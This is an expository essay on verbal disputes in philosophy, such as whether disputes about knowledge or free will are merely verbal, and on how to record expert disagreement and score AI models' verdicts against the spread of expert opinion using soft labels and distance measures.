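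The word "justified" raises the same problem. Internalists think justification depends only on something internal to the believer, while externalists think outside factors can matter too. Chalmers imagines an internalist who calls a belief justified if it rests rationally on evidence available to the person, and an externalist who calls it justified if the method that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. They might agree that the first property is tied to having reasons and the second to getting things right, and that each corresponds to a different sense of "ought". Chalmers thinks their dispute is very likely verbal, although other internalists and externalists may disagree about more than the word. He says William Alston takes a similar line in *Beyond 'Justification'*, which Chalmers regards as an in-depth application of the method of elimination to epistemology.

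This internalist and this externalist could also both say that knowledge requires justification, and seem to agree when they don't. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. An item about a dispute over "know" should therefore include what the parties mean by "justified".

### The case for a substantive dispute

Hilary Kornblith says he studies knowledge itself, not the concept of knowledge. He regards knowledge as a natural kind, which philosophers should analyse as scientists analyse other natural kinds. Intuitions help to pick out clear examples, but finding what those examples have in common is empirical work, so a correct theory may conflict with some intuitions. If he is right, two people with different theories of knowledge are like two chemists with different theories of what water is made of. The chemists use "water" for the same stuff and disagree about its nature. Giving each theory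 its own label would hide their disagreement without resolving it.

Timothy Williamson's view raises a different difficulty for the subscript gambit, because he offers no definition to label. He regards knowledge as one of the most fundamental mental states and uses it to explain other things, such as evidence. He holds that a person's evidence includes a proposition if and only if the person knows it. He also thinks knowledge requires safety, which means roughly that the person could not easily have held the belief falsely. But he says we may have to decide whether a belief is knowledge before we can decide whether it is safe. A ban on "know" would therefore make "evidence" and "safe", in his senses, hard to use as well. If he and an opponent then had nothing left to say, the reason might be vocabulary exhaustion. Chalmers accepts that some philosophers who treat the concept of knowledge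 as primitive may regard "know" as bedrock.

Chalmers also distinguishes basic concepts from fundamental properties. Spin may be a fundamental property of particles, yet he thinks people can restate disputes about a particle's spin as disputes about the role its properties play. Similarly, knowledge could be a natural kind or a fundamental mental state even if people could express every dispute about it without the word "know". To argue that the dispute over its definition is bedrock and therefore not verbal, Williamson would need to show that people can't express some disputes about knowledge without that word.

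Edward Craig starts from the purpose of the concept of knowledge. He suggests that people use it to flag reliable informants, because they need to know whom to trust. He builds his account to fit this purpose, even where it conflicts with intuitions about cases. Which of two definitions serves the purpose better is then not a verbal question. Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* provides some indirect support for the idea that the concept has a common purpose. "Know" is among the ten most common verbs in English, and linguists have identified it as one of a very small number of words with an equivalent in every language. A word this widespread plausibly serves a need that all people share.

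But the word "know" may serve more than one role. If someone planning a surprise party asks whether Eugene knows about it, "yes" can be a good answer merely because Eugene believes there will be a party. The planner does not care whether his belief is justified or whether he would be a reliable informant. Some philosophers deny that the answer is literally true, but the example makes it harder to argue that the word serves a single role because it is so widely used.

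Sosa (2007), in *Experimental philosophy and philosophical intuition*, considers the claim that experiments have discredited the intuitions about cases that epistemologists use as evidence. Ichikawa (2011), in *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology*, explains that Sosa defines an intuition as an attraction to accept a particular proposition that comes simply from considering it. On this definition, two people who give opposite answers about Smith have conflicting intuitions only if they are considering the same proposition. Sosa attributes some apparent disagreement in surveys to a difference in meaning, although Ichikawa argues that this explanation fails.

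Sosa also allows that an intuition can come from bias or faulty reasoning, so a person who answers differently may mean the same thing by "know" and be mistaken. Different answers alone therefore do not show that a dispute is verbal. Sosa does not always oppose calling a dispute verbal, however, since Chalmers cites him as having used considerations about verbal disputes to deflate parts of contextualism.

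### Chalmers's reply about roles

Chalmers, in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, suggests that Kornblith could make his point better by giving up the question of what knowledge really is. Kornblith could say instead that he cares about a certain explanatory role and has found a state that plays a crucial part of it. It would then not matter whether that state deserves the name "knowledge". One could also restate Craig's project by asking which state makes a person a good informant. Two philosophers who disagree about that have a substantive dispute, which they can state without the word "knowledge".

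Chalmers expects most philosophical terms to be associated with several roles, and different states to play different roles best. He accepts that there may be exceptions, where one role matters far more than the others or one state plays all of them best. Defenders of Craig can argue that knowledge is one of these exceptions.

Chalmers also considers arguments that start from the meaning of a word. Applied to knowledge, such an argument would run:

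1. "Knowledge" refers to knowledge₁.
2. "Knowledge" refers to knowledge.
3. Therefore, knowledge is knowledge₁.

An opponent can accept all of this and still think that knowledge₂ is the state that matters. The argument works only if both sides also accept what Chalmers calls a role premise, such as the claim that knowledge, as people ordinarily ascribe it, has high epistemic value. Rejecting the premise implies that many ordinary speakers are wrong about knowledge, which counts against rejecting it. But Chalmers thinks that strong independent arguments about value should outweigh this.

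His reply depends on a further claim about value. Suppose two people agree on how people use the word "knowledge" and on all the other properties of knowledge₁ and knowledge₂, including how valuable each is. Chalmers thinks that nothing important depends on which one is knowledge. Williamson and Jonathan Schaffer pressed the general objection that "Is knowledge the same as knowledge₁?" looks like a question about the world, and that true beliefs about the world are valuable.

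Chalmers answers that someone who lacks this truth at worst fails to recognize a fact they already know under another description. He says valuing this truth for its own sake would seem "fetishistic". If somebody offered a prize for the right answer, the parties could win it by finding out how people use the word. He contrasts this with a dispute over the exact location of a particle. That dispute is normally pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the location, studying usage would not help.

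This is persuasive for "planet", but less so for "knowledge", because epistemologists also study the value of different kinds of true belief. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable as such will deny that we can settle how valuable knowledge₁ and knowledge₂ are before finding out which of them is knowledge. Chalmers admits that he can't settle whether epistemic values are objective, and adds that if they aren't, whether a dispute is verbal may also depend on a person's values. Experts can therefore apply the broad criterion to the same dispute and still disagree about whether anything important remains.

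### One concept or two?

Some philosophers define free will as the ability to do what one wants, and others as the control a person needs to deserve praise or blame. Each side can keep its definition after hearing the other's examples. Epistemologists more often treat a definition of knowledge as a hypothesis about a concept they already share. When Gettier described a man, Smith, whose justified true belief did not seem to be knowledge, they mostly amended the definition instead of insisting that Smith knows.

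Cohnitz describes how this can happen with "bachelor". One person wrongly believes he has always used the word for any man, and another wrongly believes she has always used it for any unmarried person. Both have the same concept despite their different definitions, because both use the word for unmarried men, and they can discover this by comparing their reactions to particular cases.

If epistemologists are in this position, the labels "knowledge₁" and "knowledge₂" describe what each side says about knowledge, not what each side means by the word. Both sides use "Smith knows" to express the same proposition, so the narrow criterion classifies their dispute as not verbal. The broad criterion can still classify it as verbal, as it does when a failure to think carefully enough about the concept of lying leads someone to say that Sue lied.

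Chalmers denies that this makes all progress in analysing concepts verbal, and gives the mathematical concept of a limit as a counterexample. Mathematicians use limits to define continuous functions and derivatives, so in analysing the concept they were discovering which property could play these roles. Craig can say that "knowledge" resembles "limit", because an analysis of it shows which state makes someone a good informant, but a philosopher who sees no such role will think the word is more like "lie".

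The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many epistemologists never say whether they are analysing knowledge itself or the concept of knowledge. For those who mean the concept, calling the dispute verbal need not be a criticism. Usage is part of their subject, so their dispute could be verbal without being merely verbal in Chalmers's sense.

### Does Henry know that he sees a barn?

A case that Carl Ginet devised and Alvin Goldman published in 1976 divides epistemologists more than Smith's does. Henry is driving through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. Many epistemologists find it plausible that he doesn't know this. Sosa accepts that Henry knows it, but says he lacks a further valuable state, "reflective knowledge".

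An item based on this case could read:

> Ines and Paul agree that Henry sees the barn clearly, that his eyesight is good, and that he would have been fooled almost anywhere else in the county. They also agree on how far a passenger should rely on what Henry says and how much credit he deserves for being right. Ines says Henry knows there is a barn in front of him, because his belief is true thanks to his skill. Paul says Henry does not know this, because he could easily have been wrong. Each uses "know" with its ordinary English meaning and would give up their definition if they accepted a counterexample. Is their dispute verbal?

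The dispute is not verbal under the narrow criterion, assuming that "know" has one meaning here. Ines asserts the same proposition that Paul denies, so one of them is wrong.

To apply the broad criterion, let knowledge₁ be apt belief and knowledge₂ be true belief that could not easily have been false. Ines and Paul can agree that Henry has knowledge₁ and lacks knowledge₂. They also agree about how far to rely on him and how much credit to give him. They disagree only about whether "know" applies to someone in Henry's position, so Chalmers would probably call the dispute wholly verbal.

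A follower of Williamson could accept the broad criterion and still reject this verdict. On this view, Ines and Paul understand "know" equally well, and any disagreement about the word's meaning results from their disagreement about Henry. Chalmers concedes that an opponent could reverse the order of explanation in this way, and says he does not know whether the objection is correct.

Small changes to the item alter the verdicts. The table gives the likely answers of an expert who shares Chalmers's view of "know":

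| Ines and Paul | Narrow criterion | Broad criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary meaning of "know" and agree on everything else | Not verbal | Wholly verbal |
| Use the ordinary meaning, but disagree about Henry's knowledge because they disagree about whether a passenger should rely on him | Not verbal | Not wholly verbal |
| Each give "know" their own technical definition and agree on everything else | Verbal | Wholly verbal |

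Only the first version separates the two criteria clearly. A model's answer of "substantive" to the second could be based on the disagreement about the passenger, or only on the fact that Ines and Paul contradict each other.

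## Why experts disagree about verbalness, and how to record it

Experts disagree about verbalness for five main reasons, and each calls for a different response from anyone who wants to score a model.

### Five sources of disagreement

Experts may apply different criteria to the same facts. Two experts could accept every detail about Ines and Paul but choose different labels, because one uses the narrow criterion and the other the broad one.

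An item can also leave out information the experts need. Suppose the experts are told only that one person calls Michael Jordan tall and another denies it. In Chalmers's version of this example, the first speaker means tall for an academic and the second means tall for a basketball player. An expert who assumes this will answer "wholly verbal". Another might assume that the second speaker has never seen Jordan and believes he is short, which would make the dispute substantive. Neither expert has made a mistake, because they are judging different disputes.

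Even when an item is detailed, experts can disagree about what a party means. Manuel Vargas says he is concerned with the same sense of responsibility as Derk Pereboom, but Pereboom doubts that he is. An expert who believes Vargas will look for a substantive disagreement between them, while an expert who shares Pereboom's doubt may decide that their dispute is partly verbal. Quoting more of their work in the item might not help, since both experts may have already read all of it.

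Experts can also agree on the criterion and on what the parties mean, but disagree about whether the parties still have a substantive disagreement. Chalmers discusses Timothy Williamson's example of the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement P, either P or not-P. Classical logicians accept the law and intuitionists do not, arguably because they disagree about what "not" means. Chalmers thinks their dispute is plausibly verbal if both sides allow that "not" could have either meaning and disagree only about which one people actually use. If they instead disagree about whether both meanings are possible, he finds it less obvious that the dispute is verbal. Whether a question about possible meanings is about the world or about words is itself a philosophical problem.

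Finally, experts make mistakes. Lena and Tomas agreed that nobody deserves to suffer just for doing wrong. An expert who skimmed the item might miss this and answer "substantive", because compatibilists and sceptics often disagree about desert. The expert would presumably withdraw that answer on a second reading.

### Two meanings of "verbal dispute"

In the 2022 thesis *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, Becker argues that at least two phenomena equally deserve to be called verbal disputes. One is talking past each other, which he explains in terms of how people communicate. The other is not really disagreeing, which he explains in terms of what they believe. He argues that either can occur without the other.

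Two disputes from earlier show how much these can differ. Yahya and Nadia attach different meanings to "planet", so they talk past each other, but they also have conflicting beliefs about whether the new body has cleared its orbit. The people arguing over whether a burrito is a sandwich understand each other and have no conflicting beliefs about what is in the burrito. An expert who looks for misunderstanding would call only the planet dispute verbal, while one who looks for an absence of conflicting beliefs would call only the burrito dispute verbal.

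Koch (2025) also distinguishes merely verbal disagreement, which he treats as a matter of belief, from its counterpart in behaviour. He describes merely verbal agreement too, and a panel of experts could agree in this way. Two experts might label the squirrel dispute "wholly verbal", one because the parties misunderstand each other and the other because the parties agree about how the squirrel moved. Nobody would notice that their reasons differed until the panel scored an item like the burrito.

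Becker concludes that the dispute about what verbal disputes are is itself verbal, in both of his senses. We can check this with the method of elimination, by having experts stop using the word "verbal" and say instead whether the parties misunderstand each other, whether they express different propositions, and whether they disagree about anything besides a word. If the experts agree on all three, they were disagreeing only about the label. This is plausible for some experts who disagree about Ines and Paul, but less plausible for excluded middle, where the experts would still disagree about whether the logicians' dispute concerns anything besides the word "not".

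He also thinks both notions are worth keeping because each affects how the parties should proceed. For instance, people who misunderstand each other should explain their terms, whereas people who understand each other and agree on the facts may need to decide whether the choice of word matters. A panel could answer one question about misunderstanding and another about belief, which would remove much of the disagreement over criteria, though not disagreement about what counts as substance.

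### Telling variation from error

Researchers in machine learning face a similar problem when the people who label their data disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term human label variation for disagreements between annotators that reflect real differences of judgment rather than mistakes. She argues that researchers, who usually try to minimise such disagreements, wrongly assume that every item has a single true label.

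It does not follow that every disagreement is legitimate. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that people reason in a circle when they take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Similarly, philosophers' different diagnoses of a dispute cannot establish that more than one diagnosis is acceptable.

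One approach is to ask annotators for their reasons and later ask whether they still accept them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a premise makes a second sentence true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers classified a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

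In one item, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second sentence says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the second sentence false, explaining that the premise mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5. But the premise gives no upper limit, and the annotator later rejected their own explanation, which two of the other three annotators accepted.

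Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when they removed explanations that the writers themselves had rejected. The average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so the labels still varied considerably. When the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha reached 0.69.

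That last method produces the highest agreement, but it would be a poor choice for verbalness. If most of a panel used the broad criterion, they could vote down a sound explanation from someone who used the narrow one. Letting experts judge their own explanations avoids this problem, but they may change their minds for reasons other than noticing an error, such as switching to the broad criterion after reading a colleague's explanation. Experts should therefore review their own answers before seeing anyone else's. Discussion could reduce disagreement further, but it would make it harder to tell whether an expert had corrected a mistake or adopted a different criterion.

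Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical way to separate the sources. They treat a label as a measurement that may contain several kinds of error. In the simpler version of their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The true label is μⱼ. The other terms are errors due to the item's difficulty (βⱼ), the annotator's stable tendencies (ρᵢ) and passing circumstances such as tiredness (σᵢⱼₜ). In this version of the model, the true label is the same for everyone, so a philosopher's stable tendency to apply the narrow criterion would count as error. Chew and colleagues also have a version in which the true label can differ between annotators, and a method for assessing which version suits a dataset. To distinguish a stable tendency from a lapse, a researcher needs the same person's answer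 to the same item more than once, which is another reason to ask experts again.

Some evidence suggests that much disagreement can be fixed. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which players of an online game decided what expressions in English documents referred to. Experts who checked a sample found genuine ambiguity in only about 9% of the expressions. They attributed the other disagreements to players' errors and to limitations of the labelling scheme and the interface. Philosophers' disagreements may be harder to resolve, but a researcher should look for gaps and mistakes before treating these disagreements as differences of judgment.

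### What to repair and what to preserve

Researchers should first fix errors and underspecified items. An expert who overlooked a sentence should have a chance to correct the answer, and the item's writer should fill any gap that led experts to imagine different parties. If these disagreements stayed in the score, a model could get credit for reproducing an expert's oversight or for guessing which missing details the experts supplied.

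If experts disagree because they read invented parties differently, the writer should revise the case to state what the parties mean. The writer can't decide what a real philosopher such as Vargas meant, so if experts still disagree after reading the relevant passages, the score should include both readings and record which label is based on each.

When experts use different criteria, their labels should be kept but recorded separately for each criterion. An expert who correctly applies either the narrow or the broad criterion has made no mistake, but combining labels from both is like averaging temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A researcher can specify one criterion in the instructions, or let experts choose and record which one they used.

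The case for preserving expert disagreement is strongest when experts disagree about whether anything of substance remains in the dispute, because rewriting the item or the instructions cannot remove that disagreement without taking a side. If one expert thinks the dispute over whether mice are conscious has reached bedrock and another thinks it is empty, a single gold label would misrepresent the state of philosophy.

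### The counterexample experiment

No published study appears to measure how often philosophers agree about verbalness. The nearest evidence is about whether a case refutes a definition, which is also a judgment about concepts. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, chose ten nouns, such as "friend", and ten verbs, such as "to lie". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. A language model then described a case that the definition would misclassify, and another instance of the model revised the definition to deal with it. This cycle repeated many times.

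In one set of runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced the counterexamples and revised the definitions, for a total of 1,200 cycles. In another, three models from different companies took turns at random for 6,000 cycles. Repeating the cycle did not help much. In the three-model runs, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. Opus accepted 48% of the counterexamples at the start of those runs and 9% at the end.

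To check Opus's ratings, Drucker, the linguist Mahowald, and three philosophy graduate students each rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus runs. A counterexample was valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case. It was invalid if the definition already handled the case correctly, or if the case was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. On average, the human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60% of them. Of the 300 human judgments, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those the human rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

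The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, with averages calculated from the figures for each pair:

| Raters compared | Agreement | Average agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans (ten pairs) | 57–78% | 68% | .10–.38 | .27 |
| One human and Opus (five pairs) | 57–72% | 64% | .23–.46 | .33 |
| Human majority and Opus | 68% | – | .42 | – |

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

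κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of items to which the raters gave the same label. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the share expected if each rater used each label at their usual rate but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two raters each accept 32% of counterexamples. By chance, both would accept about 10% (0.32 × 0.32) and both would reject about 46% (0.68 × 0.68), so they would agree on about 56%. If they agree on 68%, kappa is only about .26. Two of the human pairs agreed on 68%, and their kappas were .26 and .30.

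The gap can be much larger when one label dominates. Suppose two experts each diagnose 100 disputes, calling 90 wholly verbal and 10 substantive. They would agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is .11. Despite this 84% agreement, they agree on only two of the 18 disputes that at least one of them called substantive.

Kappa can mislead too. Opus agreed with individual humans slightly less often than they agreed with one another, yet its average kappa was higher, mainly because it accepted far more counterexamples. A rater who accepts 32% and a rater who accepts 60% would agree on only about 46% by chance, and lower chance agreement gives a higher kappa for the same raw agreement. The kappas alone therefore don't show that Opus was a better judge than the humans.

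Drucker and Mahowald reasonably conclude that the ratings contain a real signal, since agreement exceeded chance. The raters also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated between every pair of human raters (.23 to .52). But the kappas are low for people with relevant training who were judging short, concrete cases. To judge verbalness, an expert must interpret two parties and decide what remains of their dispute, so much higher agreement would be surprising without careful instructions.

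Some of the disagreements resemble those over verbalness. One definition said that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample, and one thought the definition correctly counted the remark as an accusation. The fifth said the definition was ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong. Rewriting the definition might have removed some of this disagreement.

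In another case, the proposed counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five humans said this isn't a game. Opus accepted it as one, appealing to ordinary usage and to psychologists and game theorists. The raters could all agree about what the children were doing, so their disagreement may itself have been verbal.

### What the PhilPapers survey measured

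In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed 1,785 philosophers. Its *Survey Results* show that on free will, 59% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will. Another 2.5% said the question was too unclear to answer, and about 1% said there was no fact of the matter. Of the 1,025 answers on the analysis of knowledge, about 24% favoured justified true belief, 32% another analysis and 31% no analysis, while 15% gave some other answer.

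PhilPapers did not ask whether either dispute was verbal, and we can't infer an answer from these figures. Someone with Daniel Dennett's views would choose "compatibilism" while believing that some sceptics differ from him only in terminology. Choosing "no fact of the matter" comes closer to saying the dispute is verbal, and it would suit Mark Balaguer's view that the ordinary concept of free will is too imprecise to settle the question. But a question can lack a determinate answer even when the dispute over it isn't verbal.

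The 24% who favoured justified true belief are a surprise, given how widely epistemologists accept Gettier's counterexamples. The respondents came from all areas of philosophy, which may partly explain the result. Some may also use "justified" so strictly that Smith's belief about Jones's Ford doesn't qualify. They could then agree with supporters of another analysis about every case and differ only over the word "justified". We can't tell from the survey how many respondents this describes.

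One PhilPapers Survey question does bear on verbalness. It concerns the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on the world. About 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the distinction, and 26% rejected or leaned against it. A philosopher who rejects it may also doubt that anyone can separate disagreements about words from disagreements about the world, and so object to all three labels. Chalmers hopes to avoid this objection by explaining verbal disputes without assuming the distinction, then using verbal disputes to reconstruct a version of it. A panel should still allow experts to reject the question of whether a dispute is verbal.

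### A recording form and an invented panel

A form with five fields would preserve the information that a bare label loses:

| Field | What the expert records |
|---|---|
| Label | Wholly verbal, partly verbal or substantive, or an objection to the question |
| Criterion used | Broad, narrow, or another criterion in the expert's own words |
| Reading of the parties | What each party means by the disputed word, and any assumption the item does not state |
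| Residual disagreement | What the parties still dispute after a ban on the word, or "none" |
| Confidence | How likely the expert thinks it is, from 0 to 100%, that the label is right under the stated criterion |

Experts should write "none" when they find no residual disagreement, because a blank could also mean that they skipped the question. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three people label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of them labelled only 184. When the researchers counted her blanks as judgments that no emotion was present, her agreement with each of the others was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to nearly 0.4 when they compared only the sentences she had labelled. They concluded that she hadn't fully engaged with the task, rather than that she had read the novel differently.

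The confidence field also distinguishes hesitant answers from firm ones. Some of Drucker and Mahowald's raters added comments such as "I'm not entirely sure", but a yes-or-no rating doesn't record that doubt. Two experts who choose different labels with 55% confidence disagree much less than two who do so with 95% confidence.

To illustrate how the form works, suppose ten experts receive this item. Both the item and the panel are invented.

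> Ana says chess is a sport, and Ben denies it. They agree about the rules of chess and how people play it. Ana says a sport is any organised contest of skill, but Ben says a sport must also be physically demanding. Ana adds that tournament chess is physically demanding anyway, and Ben disagrees. Is their dispute wholly verbal, partly verbal or substantive?

| Experts | Criterion | Reading of the parties | Residual disagreement | Label |
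|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Broad | They disagree about what "sport" means | None that belongs to the dispute | Wholly verbal |
| 3 | Broad | They disagree about what "sport" means | Whether tournament chess is physically demanding | Partly verbal |
| 2 | Narrow | Each uses "sport" in a different sense | Whether tournament chess is physically demanding | Partly verbal |
| 2 | Narrow | Both use "sport" in its ordinary English sense | Whether tournament chess is physically demanding | Substantive |

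The pooled result is three votes for "wholly verbal", five for "partly verbal" and two for "substantive". "Partly verbal" has the most votes, but it has no majority under either criterion. The experts who used the broad criterion split three to three between "wholly verbal" and "partly verbal", and those who used the narrow criterion split two to two between "partly verbal" and "substantive".

The four experts who used the narrow criterion split because the item doesn't say whether Ana and Ben intend to use "sport" in its ordinary sense. If the writer added that they do, all four would presumably answer "substantive". The pooled count would then be three, three and four, making "substantive" the most common label. If the writer said that each was using a personal definition, all four would presumably answer "partly verbal", and the count would be three, seven and none. Any metric that compared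 a model with the pooled labels would therefore depend heavily on a detail the experts had to guess.

Neither addition would settle the split under the broad criterion, because Chalmers's paper supports both sides. By his working test, the disagreement about physical demands is not part of the dispute over whether chess is a sport, because Ana would still call chess a sport if she came to agree that it is not physically demanding. But the dispute also fits his description of a partly verbal one, because Ana and Ben would still have something to disagree about if they both used Ben's meaning. These six experts read Ana and Ben the same way and use the same criterion, so their three-to-three split is the part of the result that a score should preserve.

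## Scoring a verdict against the spread of expert opinion

The invented panel on whether chess is a sport gave three votes for "wholly verbal", five for "partly verbal" and two for "substantive". A majority vote would make "partly verbal" the gold label, and a model would score a point if its top answer matched.

If five experts on a panel choose "partly verbal" and three choose "wholly verbal", majority voting produces the same gold label as it would for a panel that chose "partly verbal" unanimously. The label doesn't show how divided the experts were or which other labels they chose. A model that answers "wholly verbal" loses the point in both cases, although three experts on the first panel agree with it and nobody on the second does. A single changed vote could also remove the lead on the first panel, since if one of the five experts switched to "wholly verbal", the two labels would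 tie at four votes each.

A soft label keeps the share of experts who chose each verdict. For the chess panel, the shares are 0.3 for wholly verbal, 0.5 for partly verbal and 0.2 for substantive. The model also gives three numbers that add up to 1, one for each verdict, and its score is the distance between its numbers and the panel's.

### Four distances

Let qₖ be the share of experts who chose label k, and pₖ the model's probability for that label. Four measures are common, and a lower score is better on all of them:

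- Manhattan distance: Σ |pₖ − qₖ|
- Squared distance, or soft Brier score: Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²
- Cross-entropy: −Σ qₖ ln pₖ
- Wasserstein distance, for three ordered labels: |p₁ − q₁| + |(p₁ + p₂) − (q₁ + q₂)|

The table scores five possible answers against the chess panel:

| Model's probabilities | Manhattan | Squared | Cross-entropy | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of "wholly verbal" (1, 0, 0) | 1.40 | 0.78 | Infinite | 0.90 |
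| Certain of "partly verbal" (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.38 | Infinite | 0.50 |
| Certain of "substantive" (0, 0, 1) | 1.60 | 0.98 | Infinite | 1.10 |
| Evenly spread (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.33 | 0.047 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| The panel's own shares (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 |

Manhattan distance is the easiest to interpret. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes soft accuracy, the share of the experts' judgments that the model predicted correctly. With one label per expert, it equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance. The model that is certain of "partly verbal" therefore has a soft accuracy of 50%, and the model that spreads its probability evenly has 83%.

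Squaring the differences gives large errors more weight, so the squared distance is especially sensitive to overconfident predictions, as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) notes. It is also a strictly proper score, as Kohli (2026) points out in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. Under such a score, forecasters get the best expected result only by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

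Manhattan distance lacks this property, which matters when the panel is small. Suppose the panel is a single expert, drawn from a population that splits 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A model that accurately reports those shares has an expected Manhattan distance of 1.24, but a model that assigns all its probability to "partly verbal" has an expected distance of only 1.00. With squared distance, the expected values are 0.62 for reporting the shares and 1.00 for assigning everything to "partly verbal".

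Cross-entropy is harsher than either. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that even one expert chose, so one eccentric answer could make a model's average over a hundred items infinite. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 lowers the score for near-certainty about "partly verbal" to 2.31, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement value. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the panel's shares, which is above zero whenever the experts disagree. Subtracting this minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which ranks models in the same order.

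Only the Wasserstein distance uses the order of the labels. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose every expert answers "substantive". A model that puts all its probability on "partly verbal" has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and one that puts it all on "wholly verbal" has a distance of 2. Manhattan distance is 2 for both, although "partly verbal" is closer to the experts' answer because it allows that the dispute has a substantive part.

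Wasserstein distance suits the three verbalness labels for that reason, but it can score a compromise too leniently. In the earlier example, Ines and Paul agree on everything about Henry and the barn except whether he "knows". If five experts apply the broad criterion and answer "wholly verbal", and five apply the narrow criterion and answer "substantive", a model that is certain of "partly verbal" agrees with none of them. Yet its Wasserstein distance is 1.0, the same as for a model that sides with either half of the panel. Manhattan distance is 2.0 for the compromise and 1.0 for taking a side.

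The Wasserstein distance also assumes that "partly verbal" lies exactly halfway between the other two labels, which no philosopher has shown. An expert who rejects the question has no position on the scale. A benchmark could report the share of experts who reject the question separately, use the squared distance as its main score, and include the Wasserstein distance to show how large the errors are on the scale.

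### When hedging pays

A model could give the evenly spread answer in the table to every item without reading any of them. Yet that answer's squared distance is about an eighth of that of the model that correctly picked the most popular label with certainty. Scoring by majority vote reverses the ranking. The certain model gets the point, while the evenly spread answer has no top label and would match the gold label a third of the time if the grader broke ties at random.

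Hedging scores worse than certainty in the right label when experts agree. If all ten chose "partly verbal", the certain model would score 0 and the evenly spread one 0.67 on squared distance (1.33 on Manhattan). On a test where some panels are unanimous and the rest split like the chess panel, the evenly spread model beats one that is always certain of the most popular label, on both measures, if more than two thirds of the items are divided. A benchmark of well-known philosophical disputes could easily have a higher proportion than that.

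Accuracy and distance can also rank models differently on real data. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compares image models trained on single labels with models trained on the spread of expert opinion about manuscript pages. On pages it classes as transitional, the single-label models were right 44% of the time, against 24–28% for the others. But their probabilities were further from the experts' shares, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of distance between distributions) of 0.386 against 0.271–0.275. The distance comparison favors the other models, because their training targets had much the same form as the experts' shares.

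Kohli's experiments show more directly what indiscriminate hedging does. They use a natural language inference dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. Some models trained on targets that spread the same amount of probability evenly over the labels for every item, while others trained on the actual share of people who chose each label. On the most disputed third of the items, the heaviest spreading gave a slightly lower KL divergence than training on the actual shares (0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, its divergence was more than double (0.265 against 0.121).

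One remedy is to check whether a model is less certain about the items that divide people. Kohli measures this with entropy correlation, the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's probabilities and that of the human shares. Models trained on the human shares reached 0.64, while spreading probability evenly, in any amount, never got above 0.49. A model that gives every item the same probabilities gets no credit, because its entropy doesn't vary.

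Entropy correlation cannot replace a distance measure, though. If the panel splits (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a model predicts (0, 0.1, 0.9), the entropies match, but the model has put most of its probability on a verdict that no expert chose. Kurniawan and colleagues found in simulations that entropy correlation is only weakly related to the other measures. That makes it useful as a second score, because a model has to do well on both to show that it can predict which disputes divide experts and how.

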